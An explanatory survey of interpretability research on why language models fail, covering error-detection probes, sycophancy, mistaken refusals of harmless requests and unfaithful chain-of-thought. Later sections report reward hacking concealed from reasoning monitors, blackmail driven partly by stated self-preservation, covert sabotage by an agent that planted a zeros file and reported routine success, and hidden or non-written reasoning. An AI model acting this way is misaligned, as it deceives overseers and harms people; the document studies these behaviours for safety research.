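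These studies still establish more than an annotator could from one question and one wrong answer, because the researchers asked further questions or changed the wording or training, then observed what the model did.

### Whether probes detect truth or recall

One could try to separate the two causes more directly by using the model's activations. Researchers usually measure how well a probe detects errors by its AUROC, another name for the AUC used for Saban's predictions. Here it is the chance that the probe scores a randomly chosen error higher than a randomly chosen correct answer, so guessing gives 0.5.

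Suppose a probe gives two wrong answers scores of 0.9 and 0.6, and two correct answers scores of 0.7 and 0.2. The wrong answer scores higher in three of the four possible pairs of a wrong and a correct answer, so the probe's AUROC is 0.75. AUROC doesn't depend on the threshold for labeling an answer an error, so a high value doesn't guarantee good decisions at any particular threshold.

Orgad and colleagues' probes reached 0.83 to 0.95 on the three tasks they highlight. These probes read the activations of the model that gave the answer, unlike the probes of failure judges. But a probe trained on one task rarely beat the model's own output probabilities at finding errors on a different task. If the probes had found a general representation of truth, they should have transferred more easily.

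In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) argue that such probes mainly detect recall. A model that completes "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago" is wrong, but it is drawing on a real association between Obama and Chicago. With an obscure person, it may have no association to draw on and just name a city. To separate these cases, they blocked the flow of information from the person's name and measured how much the model's predictions changed. They called an error "associated" if the change was larger than the average for correct answers, and "unassociated" otherwise.

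They then tested how well different signals separated each type of error from correct answers. These are the AUROCs for Llama 3 8B:

| Signal | Associated errors | Unassociated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the subject's name | 0.65 | 0.91 |
| Probe on attention to the name | 0.58 | 0.92 |
| Probe on the last token | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| Probability of the answer (no probe) | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| Popularity of the subject (no probe) | 0.48 | 0.87 |

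The probes detected false answers well when the model had little to recall about the subject, but poorly when it recalled something false. The subject's Wikipedia page views detected the first kind of error nearly as well as the probes did, so a probe that seems to detect falsehood may largely be detecting obscure subjects.

Training Llama to refuse gave a similar result. It refused to answer 82 percent of new questions of the same type after training on unassociated errors, but only 33 percent after training on associated errors.

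Activations still contain some information about truth. An AUROC of 0.69 is better than chance, and Orgad and colleagues' probes could often pick the correct answer from several candidates. Those probes worked best on the words of the answer, whereas Cheang and colleagues seem to have read the activations before the model wrote its answer. But an error detector that does well on average could miss false answers about familiar subjects, which users may find most convincing.

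### When a probe finds what the answer omits

In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen 2.5 7B whether each of 400 short medical cases contained a hazard that required action, such as a dangerous drug interaction. Physicians had judged that 144 did. The model's replies flagged only 65 of these (45.1 percent), but a linear probe on its activations separated hazardous from harmless cases with an AUROC of 0.982. Basu and colleagues describe this as a gap of 53 percentage points between the model's knowledge and its behavior.

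The gap is probably smaller than that. The 53 points come from subtracting the share of hazards found from an AUROC, and only the share depends on a threshold. On the same measure, the probe classified 96 percent of cases correctly and the model 70 percent. The software that scanned the replies also missed some warnings because it searched for phrases such as "call your doctor" but not "contact the patient's healthcare provider". With a better list of phrases, the model's detection rate rose to 72.9 percent.

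The probe's results are also uncertain evidence of medical knowledge. A physician wrote 132 of the 144 hazardous cases, while 188 of the 256 harmless ones were real patient messages. A rule that called every physician-written case hazardous would be right 80 percent of the time and have an AUROC of 0.83, without any medical knowledge. The probe did better, but its AUROC was already 0.96 at the earliest layer tested, before most of the model's computation. Much of the signal could therefore come from vocabulary or writing style.

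Even if the probe did detect hazards, the model might not use that information. A linear probe calculates a score w · h, where h is the list of activations and w is a set of weights that researchers fit to labelled examples. The model's answer depends on different weights, which come from its own training, so information that the probe can extract may have little or no effect on the answer. For example, a probe could probably tell whether an arithmetic problem was in English or Spanish, but the language has no bearing on the sum.

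Basu and colleagues therefore tried several interventions on Qwen and on Steerling-8B, a model with built-in medical concepts that users can adjust. The table includes the strongest version of each method that steered along a direction.

| Intervention | Missed hazards corrected | Correct detections lost |
|---|---|---|
| Changing hazard concepts in Steerling | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
| Changing random concepts in Steerling | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 |
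| Strengthening features linked to hazards in Qwen | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Adding a direction at layer 22 of Qwen | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| Adding a direction at layer 23 of Qwen | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 |

The hazard concepts worked no better than random ones. The last method corrected the most errors with the least harm, but left 76 percent of the missed hazards uncorrected. Basu and colleagues ran out of computing time for a random control at that strength. At half the strength, using their direction increased correct detections by a net ten, while using a random direction reduced them by a net six, so the effect is probably real.

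These results show that the methods are poor ways to repair the model, but they don't show whether the model uses the information the probe found. The steering directions came from the difference between detected and missed hazards, while the probe separated hazardous from harmless cases. At layer 23, the steering direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.50 with the hazard direction (1 would mean they were identical). Steering can also fail because it is too crude, even if the model uses the information.

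### A model that always says yes

Sometimes researchers can find unused information without looking inside the model. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) asked Qwen3-0.6B whether each of 1,200 conclusions followed from a set of premises. Half did, and the others differed from a valid conclusion by a single change in meaning. The model said yes every time, so it was right half the time. Someone reading the transcripts might reasonably decide that it couldn't do logic, or that it was just agreeing with the user.

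A linear probe on its activations separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.964. But most of this information was also available in the model's output scores. Before a model answers, it gives each possible token a score, and the margin between two answers is:

m = score(YES) − score(NO)

If the model has to choose between these two tokens and picks the one with the higher score, it answers yes whenever m is above zero. Here m was above zero in every case, but it tended to be larger for valid conclusions (AUROC 0.887).

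The main problem was therefore the threshold. When Villuri and colleagues moved it from zero to about 2.9, accuracy rose from 50 to 81 percent on types of argument they had not used to choose the new threshold. Adding four worked examples to the prompt had nearly the same effect. The examples moved the average margin close to zero and left the ranking of the cases largely unchanged.

The comparison suggests a way to separate three situations when a model's answers are no better than chance:

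| AUROC of the margin | AUROC of the probe | Diagnosis | Likely repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | The threshold is in the wrong place | Move the threshold or add examples |
| Near 0.5 | High | The information does not reach the output scores | Requires access to the activations |
| Near 0.5 | Near 0.5 | The probe finds no usable information | None of these |

The 0.6B model is mainly in the first situation. In the 4B and 8B versions, the probe's advantage over the margin shrank to about 0.01, so probing the model's internals added almost nothing. The 8B model had a different problem, answering neither yes nor no in 113 of its 1,200 replies. Reading its output scores with an adjusted threshold raised accuracy from 84.8 to 94.2 percent.

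The third situation occurred in a task about following directions through a grid. On longer paths, the margin scored 0.54 and the probe 0.58, which suggests that the model had not worked out the final position, although it could have encoded the position in a form that a linear probe can't read.

Logic explains only part of the probe's high score on the logic task. When Villuri and colleagues removed the premises, a probe still scored 0.817, probably because many of the false conclusions sounded implausible. For conclusions that kept the same words but swapped their roles, removing the premises lowered the score from 0.915 to 0.592. These cases are better evidence that the model had compared the conclusion with the premises.

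Villuri and colleagues also had models write their own conclusions, which is closer to ordinary use. They trained a classifier on ten visible features of the answers, such as length and completeness. It predicted correctness as well as probes on the activations did, and sometimes better. Incorrect answers were often fragments or half-finished conclusions, so a reader could have spotted many of them from the text.

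## Sycophancy and mistaken refusals: one label, several internal states

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with users or flatter them at the expense of accuracy. If a user says that 18 − 12 is 5, a sycophantic model might agree and call the user brilliant. An annotator would probably give this reply one label, although it contains both false agreement and praise. A single mechanism, such as a general tendency to please the user, might produce both, or each might have its own.

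Researchers can test whether one mechanism is responsible by examining the model's activations. If it is, all these cases should share a representation, so a probe built from one kind of case should also detect the others, and changing that representation should change all the behaviours. The effect of the change is stronger evidence than the probe's result, because activations can contain information that the model doesn't use.

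### Agreement and praise

Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, ran this test on three behaviours. If c is the user's claim, y the model's answer and t the true answer, their definitions are:

sycophantic agreement: y = c, and c ≠ t

genuine agreement: y = c, and c = t

sycophantic praise: exaggerated praise of the user, whatever the answer

A model may repeat a user's false claim because it can't answer the question correctly. The researchers therefore kept only questions that the model could answer when the user made no claim. It had to answer correctly in at least 80 percent of 50 attempts and assign the right answer about 2.7 times the probability of any other. The questions covered simple sums and facts, such as which country a city is in.

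To find a direction for each behaviour, they took the average activations at the end of replies that showed it and subtracted the average for replies that did not:

w = mean(h with the behaviour) − mean(h without it)

Here h is the list of activations at one layer. In Qwen3-30B, the directions for sycophantic and genuine agreement were almost identical in the early layers, with a cosine similarity of 0.99. By layer 25 they were nearly unrelated (0.07), though they became somewhat more similar again in later layers. The praise direction's similarity to each stayed below 0.2.

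They then steered the model with multiples of w and measured all three behaviours. The table gives the average change in the steered behaviour, in percentage points. The number in brackets is the average of the largest change in either of the other two behaviours.

| Steered behaviour | Qwen3-30B | Qwen3-4B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophantic agreement | 16.6 (1.0) | 10.4 (1.5) | 7.1 (0.6) |
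| Genuine agreement | 8.7 (0.4) | 4.1 (0.2) | 7.6 (2.2) |
| Sycophantic praise | 9.3 (0.4) | 3.9 (0.0) | 38.8 (7.9) |

This is good evidence that praise and agreement are at least partly separate, so a developer who reduces false agreement can't assume that flattery will fall too. But the measure of praise is narrow. The model had to complete a sentence beginning "you are", and a classifier judged the adjective it chose. That doesn't show how often the model would flatter someone unprompted.

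The table is weaker evidence that sycophantic and genuine agreement are separate. Before steering, the model agreed with every true claim and almost no false ones, so the researchers steered towards sycophantic agreement and away from genuine agreement. A single "agree with the user" mechanism could produce the same results, because strengthening it could only add agreement with false claims, and weakening it could only remove agreement with true ones.

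A harder set of questions avoids this problem. It covers common misconceptions, such as what lies beneath Denver airport, and includes questions the model may not be able to answer. Before steering, 49.8 percent of Qwen3-30B's answers agreed with a false claim (sycophantic agreement) and 6.2 percent agreed with a true one (genuine agreement), so both rates could move. Steering towards genuine agreement raised genuine agreement to 9.1 percent and sycophantic agreement to only 50.7 percent. Steering against sycophantic agreement lowered sycophantic agreement to 45.3 percent and left genuine agreement at 6.0 percent. The effects are small, but a single agreement mechanism would not easily explain why genuine agreement rose by almost half while sycophantic agreement barely changed.

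The different directions for sycophantic and genuine agreement may still reflect whether the answer is true, rather than two ways of agreeing. The answer is false in every case of sycophantic agreement and true in every case of genuine agreement, so a model with one habit of agreeing and a separate representation of whether a statement is true could also produce different directions. Vennemeyer and colleagues leave open how sycophantic agreement relates to honesty and deception.

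A direction averaged from mixed examples overlaps with the direction for each behaviour in the mixture, so it can shift several of them at once. Earlier researchers' some success in steering "sycophancy" as a whole therefore doesn't show that it has a single mechanism. Pooling two unrelated tasks similarly hid the difference between them when Rai and colleagues found one circuit for both.

### Three motives written into the prompt

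"Sycophancy" could also cover different reasons for agreeing. Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026), in *Gotta Catch them all*, proposed three modes, drawing on research into human personality:

| Mode | Reason for agreeing |
|---|---|
| Passive affiliative (PA) | To keep the relationship warm |
| Strategic ingratiation (SI) | To win approval, often through flattery |
| Defensive conflict-avoidant (DCA) | To escape the risk of disagreeing |

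They gave Gemma-2-9B 948 situations involving social pressure, such as a respected doctor praising a patient who has doubts about her treatment. The model responded to each situation in all three modes and in a neutral version. They compared its activations at the end of the prompt, before it replied.

The activations formed four completely separate clusters. At layer 18, the neutral version was closest to the conflict-avoidant mode in 84.7 percent of cases. When the researchers compared the meaning of the written replies instead, the neutral version was closest to strategic ingratiation in 54.2 percent of cases and to conflict avoidance in 20.8 percent. They concluded that the model processes sycophancy in a conflict-avoiding way but expresses it in a socially engaged one.

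This conclusion is doubtful because each mode was a system prompt telling the model to play a certain kind of person. The conflict-avoidant prompt, for example, described someone cautious who yields to avoid backlash. Even the neutral prompt described a thoughtful and balanced person who responds honestly. The 84.7 percent figure therefore comes from comparing one role with three others and doesn't show the model's default state. Some of the closeness may come from the wording of the descriptions.

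The comparison also always assigned the neutral role to one of three sycophantic modes, even if the role resembled none of them. An AI judge scored the neutral replies at 0.35 for sycophancy, on a scale from 0 to 1, and replies in the three modes at 0.87 to 0.94. The percentages also make the contrast with the written replies look more striking than it is, since the neutral replies were about equally similar to all three modes, with averages of 0.65, 0.63 and 0.61.

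Jain and colleagues repeated part of the experiment without roles, using situations written to invite one mode or another. A probe identified the intended mode with 96.7 percent accuracy. But the situations differed, and the researchers acknowledge that the probe may have picked up regularities in their text. They call the mode names convenient handles, not explanations.

Several other results suggest that the three modes share internal mechanisms. A direction common to all three accounted for about 40 percent of the variation in how the roles shifted the activations. Of 96 attention heads, 26 mattered more for the passive affiliative mode than for the others, but none mattered selectively for either of the other modes. Adding eight directions associated with strategic ingratiation to a neutral run reproduced 98 percent of the change in behaviour. But removing 32 such directions from an ingratiating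 run had almost no effect, so the model doesn't seem to depend on them.

### One representation in Gemma, two in Llama

*Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn, 2026) divides sycophantic agreement by subject. In factual sycophancy, the model corrects a user's false claim, then accepts the claim when the user pushes back. In opinion sycophancy, the model stays neutral on a matter of opinion, then endorses the user's view.

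A language model wrote the opening exchange, and the researchers added one of ten stock phrases as the user's objection. Gemma-3-12B and Llama-3.1-8B then each replied to the objection, and GPT-5 labelled the replies as sycophantic or not. A human annotator agreed with 88 of 100 labels. The final dataset had 500 sycophantic and 500 non-sycophantic conversations for each model and subject, and the two groups had similar average lengths.

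The researchers trained probes on one kind of sycophancy and tested them on the other. These are the AUROCs:

| Training data | Test data | Gemma | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual | Factual | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| Factual | Opinion | 0.91 | 0.61 |
| Opinion | Opinion | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| Opinion | Factual | 0.87 | 0.70 |
| Both | Factual | 0.98 | 0.92 |
| Both | Opinion | 0.95 | 0.92 |

A probe trained on one kind worked nearly as well on the other in Gemma, but much worse in Llama. The probe trained on both kinds scored 0.92 on each in Llama, so that result alone would give no reason to suspect two representations.

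Steering gave a similar result. In Gemma, where the factual and opinion directions had a cosine similarity of 0.84, each direction changed both kinds of sycophancy by 63 to 82 percentage points over the range of strengths tested. In Llama, where the cosine similarity was −0.11, the opinion direction changed opinion sycophancy by 59 points and factual sycophancy by 11. The factual direction changed factual sycophancy by 22 points and opinion sycophancy by 19.

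Baez and colleagues borrow their standard of evidence from cognitive science, where researchers treat two processes as distinct if each can be impaired without the other. The Llama results only partly meet this standard, because each direction still affected both behaviours. Still, they differ enough from the Gemma results to show that "sycophancy" can correspond to a largely unified representation in Gemma and to more distinct ones in Llama. An annotator comparing transcripts of the same failure from the two models could not detect this difference from the text.

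The distinction also helps in reducing sycophancy. Using a single combined direction, the researchers could lower Llama's rates to 11 percent for factual sycophancy and 14 percent for opinion sycophancy without spoiling too many replies. Adjusting the two directions separately lowered these to 9 and 7 percent. Some improvement was likely anyway, since two adjustable strengths give more settings to choose from.

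### When a model refuses a harmless request

A user who asks how to kill a Python process wants to stop a running program. If a model refuses, an annotator might well label the refusal "misread intent", meaning that the model mistook the request for a harmful one. This is a claim about the model's internal state, which researchers can test by checking whether the model represents the request as harmful.

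Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, examined activations at two points in the prompt. The first is the last token of the user's request, and the second comes after the fixed markers that close the user's turn, just before the model replies. At each point, they compared harmless requests that the model refused with both harmful requests that it refused and harmless requests that it answered.

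The model's internal states for mistakenly refused requests tended to be closer to those for harmless requests it answered when measured at the end of the request, but closer to those for harmful requests it refused when measured at the end of the prompt. Zhao and colleagues conclude that a model can internally judge a request harmless and still refuse it. If so, "misread intent" is the wrong diagnosis for many of these refusals, and "refused a harmless request" would be a safer label.

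*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* acknowledges another possible reading, that the activations at the end of the prompt might still represent harmfulness and the model has misjudged the request by then. To test this, the researchers found one direction for harmfulness and another for refusal. Adding either direction could make a model refuse harmless requests, but in Llama 2 the two directions had a cosine similarity of only about 0.1.

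They then described a harmless request, such as making a cake, and asked the model to answer "Certainly" if the request could cause harm and "No" otherwise. Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No".

The unchanged "No" is weaker evidence than it looks, because the refusal direction makes the model produce words of refusal, including "No". The model might have given that answer whether or not it judged the request harmful. A harmful request is a better test. If the refusal direction represented harm, adding it should have reinforced the answer "Certainly", but in Zhao and colleagues' example, the answer changed to "No". This is evidence that the two directions differ.

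The position of the refused harmless requests relative to the two groups is a tendency that may not hold in every case, so it doesn't directly establish why a model refused any particular one. A developer could check this behaviourally by asking the model, in a separate conversation, whether the refused request could cause harm. If the model consistently answers no but keeps refusing, a misreading is less likely.

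*Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (Maskey, Dras and Naseem, 2026) reports a related pattern in Llama-3.1-8B. The model mistakenly refused harmless tasks on alarming text, such as judging the sentiment of a sentence about killing. The activations for these requests lay among those for answered requests of the same task, away from those for refused harmful requests. The average direction from answered to mistakenly refused requests varied from task to task, and its cosine similarity with the direction for refusing harmful requests was at most about 0.41. The two kinds of refusal therefore seem to overlap only partly inside the model, although they can look identical in a transcript.

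### Differences that may come from the datasets

In all these comparisons, the groups may differ in ways unrelated to the label. In Maskey and colleagues' study, a probe could distinguish mistaken from correct refusals almost perfectly at the first layer. As with Basu and colleagues' medical probe, this may be due to differences in wording. Maskey and colleagues acknowledge this possibility because the requests came from different datasets.

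In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes to distinguish harmful from harmless requests. The probes were more than 98 percent accurate on new examples from the same datasets, but a classifier that only counted words and short phrases also scored above 95 percent in most comparisons. The researchers then replaced the harmful content with harmless content and kept the sentence structure. The probes correctly classified only 8 to 37 percent of these requests as harmless. On the examples the researchers reworded, accuracy recovered to between 83 and 100 percent. The probes also flagged 40 to 80 percent of a set of harmless questions that contained alarming words.

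The objection applies to sycophancy too. Vennemeyer and colleagues inserted the praise into replies themselves, so their praise direction could partly reflect the words they chose. To reduce this risk, they varied the phrasing and included near-misses such as "You are not exceptional". Baez and colleagues used the models' own replies and controlled for topic, length and the wording of the objection, but they warn that incidental differences probably remain. Both models received prompts built in the same way, so the prompts alone are unlikely to explain why Llama's representations were more distinct than Gemma's, though differences between the models' replies might.

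Steering answers part of the objection, because a direction that captured only quirks of the data would be unlikely to change behaviour in the expected way. But the direction w contains every average difference between two groups of examples, including incidental ones. Successful steering therefore shows that something in w affects the behaviour, but not what.

Zhao and colleagues report that when models refuse harmless requests, the activations at the end of the request are closer to those for harmless examples than to those for harmful ones. Such requests often contain alarming words, which would likely bias the result in the opposite direction. If the activations tracked only those words, the refused requests should have fallen among the harmful examples. Sentence structure could still explain the result if the refused requests happened to be phrased like the harmless examples. Rewriting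 them in the style of the harmful examples, without changing what they ask for, would test that.

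## Whether a model's own account reveals the cause

A model's chain of thought, or the explanation it gives when asked afterwards, may not match what caused its failure, so researchers have to test such accounts. For example, a model that refuses to explain how to kill a Python process might first write in its reasoning that the request sounds violent. An annotator could take that sentence as direct evidence that the model misread the request, but something else may have caused the refusal.

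### Counting unmentioned hints

In the standard test of faithfulness, researchers ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)." If the model switches to B, the hint probably caused the change. The researchers then check whether the model acknowledged the hint in its reasoning:

faithfulness rate = switched answers that acknowledge the hint / all switched answers

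Suppose the model answers a chemistry question with a page of reasoning that never mentions the professor and ends in the wrong answer, B. An annotator would look for a mistake in the chemistry and might well find one. The label "reasoning error" would then describe a real flaw but not what led the model to B.

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) recounts earlier tests of whether models' explanations mention what influenced their answers. Turpin and colleagues (2023) added biasing features to prompts, such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert, and found that these changed models' answers without appearing in the explanations. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen et al., 2025) used six kinds of hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25 percent of the cases where one influenced it, and DeepSeek-R1 did so in 39 percent. A model that learned in training to exploit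 hints for a higher score mentioned them in less than 2 percent of cases.

Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight models, using 498 questions and the same six kinds of hint. Acknowledgment rates ranged from 39.7 percent for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 percent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Models were least likely to acknowledge hints that appealed to consistency (35.5 percent) or to the user's opinion (53.9 percent). A model's training method predicted its acknowledgment rate better than its size did.

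These rates depend on the classification method. When Young applied three methods to the same 10,276 switched answers, the overall rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. For hints about the user's opinion, two of the methods agreed barely more often than expected by chance (kappa 0.06). The total number of runs implies that each model answered each question once without a hint and once with each hint, so some of the switches may have happened by chance.

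A keyword search found acknowledgements of the hint in about 87.5 percent of the models' reasoning but only 28.6 percent of their final answers. Young suggests that the models recognise the hint's influence internally and suppress any mention of it in the answer. The figures can't establish that, because the reasoning is also written text, and a keyword can match when a model merely repeats the hint. But they show that an annotator who sees only the final answers will miss most of the acknowledgements.

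### How an unmentioned hint takes effect

Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) found in *Thought Branches* that a model's written reasoning can be relevant to its answer even when it doesn't mention a hint the model followed. They asked a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 each question 100 times with a professor's hint and 100 times without. They kept 40 questions on which the hint raised the share of hinted answers by at least 10 percentage points. For each question, they chose one response in which the model followed the hint without mentioning it.

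They then copied the first few sentences of that reasoning into a prompt without the hint and let the model continue, again 100 times. As they copied more sentences, the model chose the hinted answer more often. The increase was usually gradual, with no single sentence responsible for it. The hint had apparently biased many small choices, such as which fact to recall and whether to reconsider. Models given the hint wrote "Wait", which often signals second thoughts, 30 percent less often.

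Macar and colleagues call this "nudged reasoning". The written steps influence the answer, but they don't include what influenced the steps. They looked for a similar effect in hiring decisions by having Qwen3-8B assess identical CVs under names that suggested different genders and ethnicities. Sentences describing the candidate as overqualified pushed the model strongly towards rejection, and the name affected which considerations appeared in its reasoning. An annotator who gave "overqualified" as the reason for a rejection could be right about the last step but miss the name's influence.

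### An addition sum

A more direct test compares a model's explanation with its internal computation. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey et al., 2025) traces how Claude adds 36 and 59, using a method Anthropic describes as finding interpretable features inside the model and linking them into circuits.

The model worked along two paths at once:

| Path | What it works out | Result |
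|---|---|---|
| Approximate size | Roughly 40 plus roughly 60, and similar estimates | About 92 |
| Last digit | 6 plus 9 ends in 5 | A number ending in 5 |

The only number near 92 that ends in 5 is 95. Numbers with the same last digit are ten apart, so any estimate within 5 of the true sum leads to the right answer.

When asked how it got 95, Claude described the schoolbook method of adding the ones to get 15, carrying the 1, then adding the tens. That method also gives 95, so nothing in the transcript shows that the explanation is wrong. Claude probably learned to describe addition from people's written explanations, and separately learned to do addition by whatever method produced correct answers.

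In this example, the model explained its method after giving the answer. If it had written out the carrying first, it could have used the written digits to finish the sum, and its description might then have been accurate. Models also don't all add in the same way. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network* describes an addition module in Llama 3.1 8B that works on circular representations of numbers, somewhat like moving a hand around a clock. One wrong explanation of a sum is little evidence of how often models misdescribe their reasons for other actions, but it shows that an explanation can be wrong even when the answer is correct and the method it describes is plausible.

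### When training discourages admissions

Training can make written reasoning less informative. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for reward hacking accidentally also applied to the model's reasoning. Reward hacking means getting a high score through a shortcut that the task's designers did not intend, such as writing code that passes the tests without solving the problem.

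Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During training, terms related to hacking became 61 percent rarer in the model's reasoning, while features associated with hacking became 26 percent more common in its solutions. The share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent.

If the 26 percent increase is taken as growth in the number of hacks, then for every 100 hacks at the start:

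| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Hacks mentioned in the reasoning | 89 | 80 |
| Hacks not mentioned | 11 | 46 |
| Total | 100 | 126 |

By this rough calculation, openly discussed hacks fell by only about a tenth, while silent ones quadrupled. A monitor that counted hacking-related words would have shown a large improvement while the behaviour was getting worse.

In a comparable run where the penalty could not affect the reasoning, the model kept discussing hacks about as often as before, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the change. The run was small and did not contribute to any production model, so the figures don't show how often Gemini 4 Argon hides shortcuts. At the end, the model still mentioned nearly two-thirds of its hacks.

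Training can make a model's reasoning misrepresent its behavior even without a penalty aimed at shortcuts. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* reports that models trained with a KL penalty, which discourages a model from drifting too far from its original outputs, learned to cheat while their reasoning described honest attempts to solve the problem. This may be because ordinary-looking reasoning kept the penalty low. Rewarding only correct answers may also have this effect. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) cites research in which such training lowered faithfulness by 10 to 14 points without reducing accuracy.

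### Blackmail and the stated wish to survive

Anthropic's 2025 blackmail experiment is probably the best-known case of reading a motive from a model's reasoning. In a fictional company, an AI agent learns that it faces shutdown and that a man named Kyle is having an affair. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed him in 96 percent of runs, and several models from other companies also did so. The models often wrote that blackmail was wrong before going ahead. Some wrote that their own survival came first, so "self-preservation" seems an obvious label.

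Hopman and colleagues tested the effect of the prompt, which instructed the model to analyse the situation and consider the implications for its ability to keep pursuing its goals. Removing that instruction cut the blackmail rate in Claude Opus 4.1 from 86 to 18 percent, according to *If we had a misalignment warning shot*. Most of the blackmail therefore depended on the instruction.

This result shows that the test partly caused the high rate, and that an annotator who read only the reasoning would have missed an important cause. It doesn't rule out self-preservation. The instruction may have drawn the model's attention to a threat it would otherwise have ignored, or the model may have taken the instruction as a cue for the role it should play.

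Macar and colleagues tested the statements about survival directly. They used four open-weight models, none of them Claude, and from each collected 20 chains of thought that ended in blackmail. For each sentence in a chain, they deleted that sentence and everything after it, then had the model write 100 new continuations.

A model may repeat a deleted idea a few lines later, so the researchers kept resampling until the idea stayed away. They called the number of rounds this took the sentence's resilience. They then compared the model's final actions with and without the idea:

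importance = D(outcomes without the idea ‖ outcomes with the sentence)

D(p ‖ q) = Σ p × log(p / q)

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities differs from another and is zero if they are identical. For sentences about self-preservation, it was only about 0.001 to 0.003. If the researchers used natural logarithms, removing the idea changed the blackmail rate by less than 4 percentage points on average. These sentences also had the lowest resilience, disappearing after one to four rounds. Sentences that laid out the plan, such as threatening to expose the affair, had more influence.

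Macar and colleagues suggest that the statements about survival are closer to rationalisations than to causes. This conclusion is reasonable for the statements but less certain for a motive to survive. A model could be disposed to avoid shutdown without mentioning it, and that disposition could still shape its plan after the statements were removed. Macar and colleagues' experiment with hints showed that a cause can affect the reasoning throughout without being mentioned in it.

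They also found that the way researchers edit a chain of thought can change the result. Handwritten sentences meant to discourage blackmail had almost no effect, but sentences with a similar meaning that the model generated itself at that point sometimes eliminated it. When a handwritten edit fails, it may therefore show only that the model ignored an out-of-place sentence. Any replay that inserts text into the reasoning carries this risk.

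The original blackmail rates are no guide to current models, because Anthropic has since reported substantial progress on these tests (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026, *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*).

### Explanations written by another model

A second model's explanation of the first model's behaviour can also fail to reveal the cause. *Triggers and Diagnostics for LLM-Based Interpretability Failures in Active Inference Agents* (Raval, Shenoy and Vaidheeswaran, 2026) describes a simple agent that adjusted electricity generation to meet German demand. At each step, a language model received the agent's estimate of demand, its forecast and its chosen action, and wrote a sentence explaining the action.

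The researchers picked 20 cases for each explainer model in which the agent had moved generation in the wrong direction even though its planner rated the opposite direction higher. GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus each justified the wrong action in 16 of 20 cases, and Gemini did so in 19. They cited correct numbers but presented the mistakes as caution about costs, smoothing of demand or following the forecast.

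The prompt probably caused much of this. Asking why the agent had chosen the action implied that there was a good reason, and discouraged the explainer from checking the maths. Raval and colleagues did not test a neutral question, such as whether the action fitted the agent's estimate. They also have no record of how they selected the cases, and the models are old. The result is still a warning for anyone who asks an AI judge why an agent took a step, because the question encourages the judge to give a reason even when it can't find one.

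In another test, the researchers added 600 megawatts to the demand readings for ten steps. None of the 30 explanations mentioned a problem. This evidence is limited because the agent's estimate shifted by at most 490 megawatts, not much more than its usual error of 403 megawatts, and the explainers saw only one step at a time.

### Reasoning that the task requires

A model can follow a professor's hint without writing anything about it, but it may be unable to complete a long calculation or a complicated plan without writing down intermediate steps. The model does a limited amount of computation for each token, and the written steps let it carry results forward. If a task is too hard to do without these steps, the text must contain information the model uses, so the text is harder to fake.

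The results on planning fit this argument. Macar and colleagues found that important planning statements were hard to remove because the models kept returning to them, and that removing them had large effects. Young cites a similar finding by Lanham and colleagues, who shortened Claude models' reasoning or inserted mistakes into it. The effect on the answers varied widely between tasks, so the same model may depend on its reasoning for only some of its answers.

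How much a stated step affects the answer can also vary within a single chain of thought. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* reports that one group corrupted individual steps and found that this stopped affecting the answer after 70 to 85 percent of the chain. An annotator would have more reason to trust an early step that the rest of the work depends on than a justification near the end.

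A reader can also compare an agent's plans with what it did. In one simulation by Lynch and colleagues, Gemini 3.1 Pro worked in an AI laboratory and objected to an experiment that would remove certain representations from a model. It reasoned that cancelling the job would alert the team, then planned to have the training program load a file of zeros in place of the real data. It planted the file, reported a routine success, and admitted the change only when the project leader asked pointed questions.

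The written plan is strong evidence that the sabotage was deliberate, because Gemini described the method and the need for secrecy before acting. It is weaker evidence about why Gemini wanted to stop the experiment. Gemini wrote that it might be in a test in 12 of the 20 runs of this scenario, but covert sabotage was about as common in those runs (7 of 12) as in the others (4 of 8). Lynch and colleagues treat written reasoning cautiously and also consider what alternatives the model had and how its behaviour changed in similar runs.

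The argument from necessity will weaken if models can do more reasoning without writing it down. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) relays a report that OpenAI's Astra model uses "recurrent depth", a technique that lets it reason outside the usual written sequence. A plan that once required a page of text might barely appear in the transcript. Models may also hide information in ordinary-looking text. Young cites work by Roger and Greenblatt showing that models can encode reasoning in a form human readers would not notice.

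### Can models report their internal states?

Some of the reports models give about their internal states are accurate. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic tested this with concept injection. In this method, researchers add a pattern of activations that represents a known concept, as in steering, then ask the model whether it notices anything unusual. They can check the answer because they know which concept they added.

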